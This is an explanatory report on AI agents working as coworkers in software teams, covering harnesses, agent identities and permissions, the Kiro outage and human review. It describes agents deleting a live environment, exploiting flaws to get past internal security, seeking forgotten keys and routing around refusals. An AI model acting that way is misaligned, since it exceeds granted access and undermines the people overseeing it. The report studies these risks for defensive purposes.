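# How engineering, operations and security teams adapt to AI agents as coworkers

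## What an AI coworker is and how a change reaches production

An AI coworker is an AI agent that a company gives a standing role, access to its systems and tasks like an employee's. AI companies have sold agents under that name since early 2026. In software departments, these agents write code, change server settings and investigate failures, which developers, operations engineers and security staff used to do. Those teams then have to decide who approves a change, who responds when a live system fails, what an agent may access and change, and who is responsible for catching its mistakes.

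### Agents, harnesses and coworkers

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files. For example, it might run a command, read the error message and try a different command. A chatbot that only suggests commands is not an agent in this sense.

The model cannot do this alone, because it only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions, memory and permission rules. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, says a harness includes standing instructions, tools and their descriptions, a file system, and fixed routines, such as code checks, that run regardless of what the model produces. A harness can also combine several agents.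 Anthropic used one agent to plan, another to write code and a third to evaluate the result, and together they produced complete applications in sessions that lasted hours.

Most teams buy the model and cannot alter it, but they can change an agent's behaviour through the harness. Böckeler divides the harness into a part that the vendor builds in and an outer part that the team adds. The outer part contains guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which check its work afterwards and feed the result back. Guides include agent configuration files such as AGENTS.md, which tell an agent how to behave in a given project, and sensors include automated tests.

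OpenAI (2026) turned the coworker idea into a product on 5 February 2026, when it launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build, run and manage agents. OpenAI modelled it on how companies take on new employees, who go through onboarding, learn how the business works, get feedback, and receive access to some systems and not others. Frontier connects a company's data stores, ticketing tools and internal applications so that every agent draws on the same business information. It gives agents a place to run code and work with files, and managers tools to evaluate the results. Each agent also gets its own identity with explicit permissions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*, one access-management system covers both employees and agents, and the platform logs what agents do.

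HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers. In the launch example closest to engineering, a company's engineers spent nearly half their time looking for the causes of failed hardware tests. OpenAI reports that AI coworkers cut the search from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. However, OpenAI sells the product, and it doesn't name the customer or explain how the time was measured.

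The comparison between AI agents and employees has limits. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, spoke of "agents as teammates" in Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*. But according to Böckeler, such a teammate has no social accountability, no memory of the organisation, and no sense of which conventions the system depends on and which are only habit. A human developer brings all of that to a job without anyone writing it down.

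Agents have become more capable and more independent since Frontier's launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Developers therefore no longer have to build a special connection for each application. Such an agent can presumably also use an administration page designed only for people.

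At the end of September, OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across applications. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* reports that they were on by default in the version of ChatGPT for large companies by 2 December. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

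It is harder to establish how many engineering teams work this way. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, OpenAI said in late September that its coding agent Codex and its office counterpart ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users. The company compared this with about 5 million in June, but the June figure covers only Codex. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management platform, since May. Both totals come from vendors and include sales and office work as well as engineering. They show that agents are common in companies, but not what share of engineering teams gives them a standing role.

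### One change, made by people

At a hypothetical company, customers upload photographs. Uploads above 10 megabytes fail, a customer complains, and a support worker opens a ticket, an entry in the team's to-do list. A developer takes the ticket, reproduces the failure on a laptop and finds two causes. The application rejects large files, and the servers that resize the pictures have too little memory for large ones.

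Fixing the first cause takes one new line of application code. To fix the second, the developer raises the memory figure in a file rather than changing the server directly, because the company uses infrastructure as code. Its engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform builds them from those descriptions. The file is also the approved record of how the servers should be set up.

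Both edits go into a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review. A second developer reads the edited lines, and so does an operations engineer, because one of the lines affects servers. If the change had affected permissions, someone from security would probably have read it too. When the reviewers approve, the developer merges the change into the main code.

The CI/CD pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases each change, runs alongside the review. Böckeler recommends running quick checks before the merge, such as fast tests and linters (programs that flag simple errors and breaches of style), then repeating them after the merge along with slower, more resource-intensive ones. At the photograph company, the pipeline next installs the new version in staging, which copies the live systems but is hidden from customers. A tester successfully uploads a 20-megabyte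 picture there, and an operations engineer approves the release to production, the systems customers use.

The pipeline needs credentials to install anything in production. These are the keys, passwords or tokens that prove a person or program has the right to act. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its current task needs, so this pipeline's key can update the photograph service but cannot delete the customer database. This limits the blast radius, meaning everything that one mistaken or hostile action can damage. A thief who stole this key would put photograph uploads at risk, but not everything else that an administrator's key can reach.

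At two the next morning, several customers upload large pictures at once and the servers run out of memory. Monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer, whose job is to respond to such alerts at any hour, find the cause and restore service. The engineer reads the logs, links the failure to the afternoon's release and goes back to the previous version. Later that day, the developer raises the memory figure again and releases a corrected change.

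Developers are responsible for what the software does and for the quality of its code. Operations engineers keep it running. They look after the servers and the pipeline and cover most of the on-call shifts, although in many companies developers take turns too. Security staff decide which people and programs can access which systems, revoke credentials when necessary, and lead the response to a break-in. This division of labour is also a safeguard, since at least five people looked at the photograph fix and most of them had not written it.

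### The same change, made by an agent

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that began with an empty code repository in late August 2025 and let Codex write everything that went into it. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agent and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months.

Given a single prompt, an agent in that repository can reproduce a reported bug in its own running copy of the application, record a video of the failure, write a fix, confirm in the application that the fix works, and record a second video. It then opens the pull request, responds to comments, repairs any build failure and merges the change. If the photograph fix were handled this way, with what vendors now offer for the start and end of the process, nearly every step would happen without a person looking at it.

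Reading user complaints may be the first step that people stop doing. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a developer whose agent collects user feedback and writes bug fixes in response. With such an agent, nobody has to ask whether the company wants a change, such as larger uploads, unless a rule requires it.

A person who writes code by hand has read every line of it, but when an agent writes the code, the pull request is the first chance for a person to see the change. On Lopopolo's team, people may review pull requests but do not have to. Agents review one another's work, and the agent that wrote the change revises it until the reviewing agents have no more objections.

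The automated checks still run, but Codex also wrote the team's tests, pipeline configuration and release tooling. An intermittent test failure often leads to a rerun instead of blocking the merge. The video replaces the tester in staging, and watching it is optional. If a company's pipeline automatically releases every merged change, the agent releases a change by merging it.

After the release, an agent can be the first to respond to an alert. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* describes a dot that picks up a software bug alert in Slack, a workplace chat service, and starts investigating. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, an undated guide for managers, assigns agents to read logs, search for the suspect change and draft an urgent fix, while an engineer confirms the diagnosis and approves the repair. A person still checks this step but mainly reads the agent's explanation,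 whereas the on-call engineer for the photograph service had read the logs themselves.

People still handle the start and end of the process. Lopopolo's engineers set priorities, turn user feedback into criteria that a finished change must meet, and judge the outcome. The agent brings in a person "only when judgment is required", and the agent usually decides when that is. His account is an uncertain guide to other companies because it is OpenAI's report on its own tool, covers an internal test product, and gives figures for output but none for failures. Lopopolo warns that the result depends on how the team built this repository, and that others should not expect it without a similar investment.

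An agent that takes over the work of the developer, the release pipeline and the on-call engineer needs the credentials each of them held separately, though not necessarily all at once. If it does hold them all at once, it could do more damage than any person it replaces. Vendors have begun to build in limits. Engadget notes that Dots have read-only tools when doing background research, and Business Standard reports that they need a user's explicit consent before they change a password or permanently delete data.

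### How teams measure delivery

Many software teams judge their delivery by five measures from DORA, a research programme at Google. The definitions below follow *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey). The last column applies them to an imagined week at the photograph company with 20 deployments (installations of a new version in production), including the corrected fix.

| Measure | Definition | Photograph company |
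|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a given period | 20 a week |
| Change lead time | Time from recording a change in version control, the code's shared history, to running it in production | Recorded at 10:00, live at 16:00: 6 hours |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a return to the old version | 1 in 20: 5% |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time needed to recover from such a deployment | Failure at 2:00, service back at 2:40: 40 minutes |
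| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and result from an incident in production | 1 in 20: 5% |

DORA has changed its definitions, so older and newer figures are not always comparable. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that recovery time used to include failures with outside causes, such as a power cut in a data centre. In 2023 DORA limited recovery time to failures caused by a change, and in 2024 it added the rework rate as a separate metric.

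Agents make these measures somewhat less reliable. Lead time normally includes the time a pull request waits for a reviewer, so dropping human review shortens it even if the software gets no better. All five measures are also based on deployments. If an agent deletes a database by running a command directly in production, no deployment has failed, so that week's figures can still look excellent.

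### Two disputes

People who accept everything above still disagree about what teams should do in two areas, one of which is access. Companies can already limit what employees and programs may do, and it is not obvious that agents need anything more. Frontier places AI coworkers under the same access management as staff. Microsoft gives agents a separate type of identity, so that a security team can restrict a suspect agent without restricting the employee who uses it.

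OpenAI has published two approaches to checking code changes. In its guide for managers, agents do the first review of a pull request, and engineers "own the final review and merge process". On Lopopolo's team, also at OpenAI, a change can reach the main code before any person has read it.

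## Whether agents need new controls: two views

Some engineers and officials think agents need little more than the limits companies already place on employees and programs, properly applied. Others think an agent differs enough from both an employee and an ordinary program to need its own account, credentials and records. An outage at Amazon in December 2025 has become a test case for both views.

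### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents servers and software to other companies, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times for a February 2026 report. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which presumably means the servers and settings the system ran on. The system was interrupted for 13 hours.

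The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. Storage, databases and computing kept running.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave the tools that engineer's permissions. The engineers made the change without a second person's approval, which they would normally have gotten. One senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees linked the earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant.

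Amazon told the newspaper that both cases were "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon then published a rebuttal in which it traced the outage to a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the two statements are compatible if that incident had effects only inside the company.

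Amazon added safeguards afterwards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production.

The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on the cause. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to clear it of blame. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some of the employees it quotes doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of error. Amazon wrote a postmortem, but only for internal use.

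### The case for existing discipline

Amazon's argument applies well beyond Kiro, because existing controls work without anyone having to predict how an AI model will behave. A role without permission to delete servers stops a careless engineer, a faulty script and an agent equally well. Peer review can catch a bad plan whether a person or an agent wrote it. If a team keeps its test environment separate from production, a mistaken deletion during testing destroys only a copy. A team that has practised restoring its backups can recover if a deletion does reach production.

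Past break-ins also support this view. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical standards many companies follow, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe how companies now give agents access to their systems. Employees share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents keys that never expire and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. Administrators grant a broad role where a few permissions would do. Fisher and Galluzzo call these "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", and note that stolen long-lived keys caused serious incidents well before agents arrived. Standards for issuing short-lived, narrowly limited credentials already exist.

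The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) advises companies to handle AI security within their established security frameworks and not as a separate discipline, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and face many of the same threats. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued the guidance jointly. There is also an organisational reason to avoid a separate programme for agents, which could leave two teams each assuming that the other is monitoring a given server.

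The case for existing discipline depends on companies applying it, which is its weak point. Fisher and Galluzzo admit that many still do not limit access to the moment someone needs it. AWS normally required a second approval, but the engineers using Kiro went ahead without one. Defenders of existing discipline can answer that a company that skipped an old control should enforce it before inventing another. That answer is fair for Kiro, but it is weaker if agents make old lapses much more damaging.

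### The case for controls of their own

Most companies have two kinds of account. A user account belongs to a person, who can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. A service account belongs to a program, such as the pipeline that installs new releases. The program follows steps that someone wrote in advance, so an engineer can list the permissions it needs and refuse the rest.

An agent chooses its steps as it works, as a person does, but it cannot be held accountable for them, and it often acts on someone else's behalf. This makes least privilege hard to apply. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". An agent with too few permissions gets stuck partway through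 its task, which tempts engineers to grant too many.

Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST defend the old standards, but they too expect agents to make broad access more dangerous. An agent with a general instruction may try several ways to reach its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected it to use. They warn that even under tight limits, an agent may find a forgotten key that still works and use it to gain more access.

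Another problem arises when an agent has more rights than the person instructing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", and it is older than AI. However, a conventional update program could not have accepted the second request, because it cannot take instructions in ordinary language.

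Incidents are hard to investigate when an agent shares an engineer's account. If the agent deletes files, the log records the deletion under the engineer's name, and an investigator cannot tell from it whether the engineer typed the command, approved it or never saw it.

### How a separate agent identity works

Suppose that the photograph company asks an agent to raise the memory figure for its picture servers. With the controls that NIST and the six agencies describe, the work would go roughly like this:

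1. An administrator creates an account for the agent with its own cryptographic keys, which other systems use to verify that a request comes from that agent. The administrator also enters the agent in a register that lists its permitted role. Company systems refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register.
2. A named employee becomes the agent's owner. "Every agent should have a human owner," as a commentator named Surace put it in Enterprise Security Tech. The owner signs off on which systems the agent may touch and which risks it may take.
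3. A developer gives the agent the task but not a password. The agent instead receives a token through OAuth 2.0, an existing standard for letting one program act for a person. The company's records link the token to both the agent and the developer, and the token carries only part of the developer's rights.
4. The token covers this task alone. It lets the agent edit one file and open a pull request, but not delete a server, and it expires when the job is done. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets a company specify the permitted action in this much detail.
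5. A central service checks every request the agent makes against the company's rules. If the company checked only once, at the start, an attacker who took over the agent later could keep using the original permission.
6. The log records what the agent did and for whom. The agent itself cannot edit the log.
7. When the work ends, the company withdraws the agent's access. Someone also regularly compares the register with the agents that are actually running, to find any that a team forgot to remove or never registered.

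Much of this technology is older than AI agents. Companies already use OAuth, for example, to let one application read another's data. The rule about who holds which rights is what changes. The agent is treated as separate from its operator and has fewer permissions, and the record shows both the agent and the operator. OpenAI's Frontier and Microsoft's agent accounts are commercial versions of this idea.

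The scheme is hardest to apply on developers' own computers, which is where many developers use agents most. An agent running there under the developer's login can impersonate the developer and use everything the developer has access to. A central register may not list it. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend putting such agents in a secured harness or a sandbox.

Credentials determine which actions an agent can take, but no account system can ensure that it takes them sensibly. An agent with permission to delete servers can still delete the wrong one.

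### Where official guidance falls

Official guidance mostly draws on both views. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want existing security frameworks to cover agents, but warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to them. They recommend nearly every step in the list above, including a distinct identity for each agent, a trusted register, credentials that expire when the job is complete, and a fresh check for each request.

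The agencies are stricter than many companies would like on two points. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out letting one rebuild a live system. They also want a system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, however, usually lets its agent judge when to bring in a person. The agencies' guidance is expert judgment, since it illustrates risks with invented scenarios and gives no measurements of how well the controls work.

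In its January 2026 request for information (Federal Register, 2026), NIST noted that organisations were already using established practices, such as least privilege, alongside novel ones, such as an instruction hierarchy. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of an agent's instructions so that, for example, a company's rules outrank text on a web page.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed the filings and found that the most frequent requests included agent identities with limited credentials, least privilege across tools, and monitoring that lets a company reverse an agent's actions. Because respondents chose to take part, the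 filings indicate what interested organisations want but not whether those controls work.

NIST has not yet turned this into detailed rules. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses. The NIST centre that runs the project, NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists no finished practice guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.) NIST also plans versions of its main catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had a draft outline for predictive AI but nothing for agents.

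The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published its own interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will replace it. The centre also wants companies to be able to trace each action to a particular system or user and to shut an agent down in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Cunningham (2026), who works for the security vendor Darktrace, adds that the advice includes giving agents distinct identities.

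OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, now has separate top-ten lists for applications built on language models and for agentic applications. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that existing frameworks like the first list concentrate on weaknesses in the model and may miss attacks that are possible only against agents.

### Which control would have stopped Kiro

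Examining each control separately is more useful than arguing about whether to blame the engineer or the agent, as Amazon and its critics have mostly done. The judgments below are based on the published accounts, which omit the agent's task and exact permissions.

| Control | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | Probably, if the reviewer saw the plan to delete | No, AWS normally required it |
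| Correct role for the engineer | Yes, if the correct role did not allow deletion | No |
| Permission prompt | Only if the engineer saw it and refused | Specific to agents, but already Kiro's default |
| Separate identity with the engineer's full rights | No, but the log would have named the agent | Partly |
| Separate identity with fewer rights than the engineer | Yes, if those rights did not include deletion | The principle is old, but applying it between an agent and its operator is new |
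| Register of agents and removal after use | No, the agent was in active, approved use | Partly |
| Tested backups | No, but they might have shortened the 13 hours | No |

Either of two old controls, a second approval or a role with the correct permissions, would probably have prevented this incident. The main safeguard Amazon added, peer review for production access, is one that software teams have used for decades. Much of what the newer controls add would have made no difference, because Kiro did not steal a key or keep running after its task ended, and the engineers knew it was running.

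*AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, rejects the claim that anything was misconfigured. It argues that if Amazon gave its AI tools the operator's permissions and did not require peer review, the agent had the access Amazon intended. This goes a little too far, because the engineer's role could also have been misconfigured. But the post does identify the one new control that matters in this case, which is to give the agent its own, narrower permissions. Under Amazon's practice, the agent inherited any excess permissions the engineer had. With a smaller set of its own, Kiro would not have been affected by a mistake in the engineer's role.

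Gizmodo's objection is simpler. A person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that the access was dangerous whoever had it, but not that an engineer repairing Cost Explorer would have been as likely to delete the environment and start again. If agents choose drastic repairs more often than people do, the same permissions are riskier with an agent, and a company has reason to give agents fewer.

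Amazon itself has since made one rule specific to AI. In March 2026, its retail business moved to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

### What evidence would separate the two views

The most direct evidence would come from a company comparing how often agents and people damage live systems per thousand changes, when both have the same permissions and do similar work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but the newspaper's report contains no figures from Amazon. The employees' count of two outages can't be turned into an error rate without the number of changes that went well. Similar rates would support the view that existing discipline is enough, while a much higher rate for agents would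 justify giving them fewer permissions than their operators.

Evidence from companies that already had the old controls in place would also help. If agents still caused serious damage there, those controls would look insufficient. Researchers would have to define beforehand what counts as having the controls in place, because almost any failure can be described afterwards as a lapse in one of them. For instance, an incident in which an agent uses a forgotten key is evidence both that agents go looking for keys and that somebody failed to delete one.

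A third comparison could follow companies as they move agents from employees' accounts to separate agent accounts. The registers and extra credentials are worth the effort if incidents do less damage after the move or investigators trace them faster; otherwise, they are mostly paperwork.

In the Kiro case, the answer depends largely on whether the engineer's role, correctly configured, would still have included the right to delete the environment. If not, Amazon is right that fixing the role was enough. If so, the same deletion could have happened with every setting correct, and only a second reviewer or a smaller set of rights for the agent could have prevented it.

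## Whether people or agents should do the checking: two views

A second reviewer, whether a person or an agent, would probably have stopped the Kiro deletion. Some engineers want a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves every change that could do serious harm. Others want agents to check changes and respond first when a live system fails, calling a person only for problems the agents cannot solve. Both sides can cite Amazon. After its retail site failed several times in one week of March 2026, the company reportedly asked for more human review. In June, one of its security leaders argued that people do a poor job of approving agents' actions when they have to do it repeatedly.

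### Amazon's retail outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed the failure on "a software code deployment".

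Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, devoted the next weekly operations meeting to the outages. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that an internal document traced the pattern to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the document's reference to AI before the meeting.

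Treadwell also reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon had always reviewed code, but according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a separate approval just for AI output was new.

In a public correction on 11 March, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon then dropped or narrowed, but this is unclear from the published accounts.

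People disagree less about tightening checks temporarily. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes extra checks on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The HR Digest quotes him as also promising "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule, such as refusing any release that fails a test, while an agentic one presumably has an agent do the checking. Amazon therefore seems to have meant the extra checks to be temporary and planned to have software do more of the checking later.

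The one incident that Amazon links to AI complicates the case for human approval, because a person already stood between the AI and the live system. An AI tool drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed it. A senior colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, which is a reason to ask for senior reviewers in particular. But Amazon also said that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, and limiting that spread would have helped regardless of who was reviewing.

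In October, Amazon revised its role guideline, which sets out what it expects of software engineers. The accompanying memo appears in Terkowitz (2026), *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. It predicts that AI will be at the centre of software engineering, but tells engineers and managers to judge work by its long-term outcomes. It calls several common measures deeply flawed, including the number of code changes, reviews and tokens (units of text that a model processes) an engineer uses. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that some employees had been running MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code, just to raise their token counts.

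The guideline covers how Amazon judges engineers, not who signs off on a change, but it still affects checking because an engineer whose manager counts reviews has a reason to approve quickly. Engineers also still face pressure to use AI. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo welcomes engineers' reports that AI did not help them but also recommends looking at the tenth percentile of AI use to find teams that aren't adopting it.

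### Why a more capable agent may be harder to rescue

The theoretical argument for keeping people involved is about what happens when the automation fails. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, starts from Ashby's law, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. The law holds that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to handle.

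Suppose the photograph service can fail in 12 ways, and a repair script can restart it, return it to the previous version or add memory. If each response fixes only one kind of failure, the script can fix three of the 12. More generally, if no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R different outcomes. Real repairs are less narrow, since a restart fixes many faults, but a controller still needs a wide range of responses to handle a wide range of failures.

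Hochstein accepts that an agent could do on-call work in general and expects it to fix many incidents, because an agent that writes its own commands can respond in an enormous range of ways. That range also makes its behaviour hard to predict. This becomes a problem when the agent can't fix a failure, because engineers then have to understand both the failure and whatever the agent has done about it. Hochstein compares this with the crashes of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, in which complex control systems behaved in ways the pilots did not expect.

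He predicts an outage roughly like this. A team lets its agents repair live systems without asking, and for a long time that works. Then the agents misread a failure, try a repair that makes things worse, and try others. An agent pages a person, or a person notices that something is badly wrong, only after those attempts. By then the failed repairs have obscured the original fault, and the engineers may have to fight agents that are still making changes.

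This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no case of on-call agents doing it. His nearest evidence is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security and reach their goals. He concludes that agents can behave in ways no colleague would. He also expects more advanced models to be harder to reason about, because they will become more complex but not necessarily more like people.

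In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over in an emergency. But automation takes away the practice operators need to keep their skills, so they are likely to be out of practice when they have to step in. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out if they haven't been running it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

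The two arguments suggest that agents could shorten ordinary outages but make the rare bad one worse, because the system gets harder to understand (Hochstein) and engineers get worse at understanding it (Bainbridge). But neither argument shows that a person should approve every change. Bainbridge also wrote that people cannot watch a display effectively for long when very little happens on it, and a reviewer whose agents are nearly always right is in much the same position.

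### Agents as first responders

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that on-call work is organized around the scarcity of human attention. To avoid waking engineers for small problems, such as an error rate slightly above normal, teams set alerts to go off only for large ones. Engineers also write runbooks, which are step-by-step repair instructions that a tired colleague can follow at night. If an agent can investigate alerts cheaply, a team can set far more of them and may catch a fault while it is still small.

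In Tane's scheme, thousands of lightweight checks flag possible issues, and an agent investigates each one. It closes false alarms and records its reasons. For a real fault, it tests several explanations in parallel against logs, measurements, recent releases and the code. If it can fix the fault, it does so through an automated action or a pull request that contains the evidence. Otherwise, it pages an engineer and hands over its findings. Tane would run the same process before a merge. For every pull request, an agent would consider how the change might harm production, then test each idea against the live system.

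The scheme keeps more human approval than the essay's title suggests. When the agent opens a pull request, an engineer still approves or rejects the fix but no longer does their own investigation.

Tane says at the end of the essay that he is building a company, Polylane, on this idea, so he gains if teams accept it. He offers no measurements of how often agents diagnose faults correctly. He proposes a small trial that needs no new product, in which an agent with read-only access posts its findings on one noisy alert for two weeks and the team counts how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This would test the agent's diagnosis on common alerts, where it is likely to do well. It wouldn't test Hochstein's worry, because an agent that can only read cannot make an outage worse, and two weeks of a routine alert may contain nothing new.

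Tane and Hochstein both expect agents to handle most incidents, and both want a person to handle the rest. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise when it can't handle an incident and stop, but Hochstein thinks it may keep trying.

### Approval under repetition

Tane complains about how much human attention checking takes, while Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, doubts the quality of that attention. He made his remarks in a June 2026 interview with The Register, and The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* and other outlets repeated them. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Brandwine was already speaking at an AWS conference in 2017 about the "normalization of deviance", in which people skip a safety step, nothing bad happens,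 and skipping it becomes normal.

Brandwine gives the example of a hospital emergency room, where new staff run to every alarm, but most alarms are false and people eventually stop responding. He expects the same of anyone who approves agents' actions all day. They do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Hembree adds that the effects of a poor decision about an agent may appear only much later, so reviewers get little warning that they have become careless.

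Brandwine also describes a problem he calls goal-seeking. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, much as Kiro did with its environment. If the system just refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got better results by telling the agent why the action would cause an outage. If that is right, a reviewer who rejects an action without explaining why may not have removed the danger.

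Brandwine proposes replacing step-by-step approval with "accountability end to end", which combines separate, narrowly limited agent identities with automated rules that block dangerous actions. Employees described Amazon's practice at the time of the Kiro outage differently, so either Amazon has changed it since or the two accounts conflict.

The headlines were stronger than what Brandwine said. He said a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", and Clubic reports that he objects to approval at high speed. Playtech.ro's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* describes Amazon's position as keeping human approval for cases where it is absolutely necessary. Brandwine supports his claim with an analogy and his experience at Amazon, and the coverage gives no figures on how fast reviewers get worse. Amazon also sells products for running large numbers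 of agents, and Hembree observes that these are worth less to a customer who must approve each action by hand.

A year earlier, another Amazon executive, AWS vice-president Stefano Soatto, had made a related point in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), saying that "not all humans are trustworthy". In the same article, George Lee of Goldman Sachs said that his bank uses human checkers, especially for sensitive work, because AI output is probabilistic. The two remarks are compatible, since AI output can need checking even if a person may not always be the best checker.

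### What each view asks of a team

Human approval takes a lot of senior engineers' time. Tane has seen teams in which one engineer ships more than ten pull requests a day with agents. A team of ten working at that rate would have 100 changes a day to review. At ten minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of reading, or a full day for two senior engineers. The team can hire reviewers, slow the agents down or require approval only for the riskiest changes. According to a commentary from Carleton University, AI has only sped up the old bottleneck if people still need to check much of its output.

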